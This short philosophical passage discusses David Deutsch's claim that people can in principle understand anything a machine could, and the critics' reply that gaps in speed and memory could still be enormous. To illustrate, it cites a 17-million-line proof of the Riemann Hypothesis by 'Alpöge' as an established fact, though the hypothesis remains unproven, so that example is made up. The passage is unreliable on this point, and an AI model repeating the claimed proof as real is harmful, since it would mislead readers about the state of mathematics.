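Deutsch holds that people can in principle understand anything that can be understood. If so, no machine could surpass us in the way we surpass mice, because a mouse can never learn calculus, while we could eventually follow any explanation the machine gave us. The machine's only advantages would be speed and memory, and people can partly make up for those with computers and notes. Critics usually reply that people may be unable to understand in practice what they could understand in principle. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has 17 million lines, and at ten seconds a line, reading it once would take a person about 24 years of full-time work. Understanding it would take longer, although mathematicians may well find a shorter version. A machine that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person could produce explanations far more quickly than people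 could read them. Deutsch may be right that machines and people wouldn't differ in kind, but his argument doesn't limit how large the differences in speed and memory could be.
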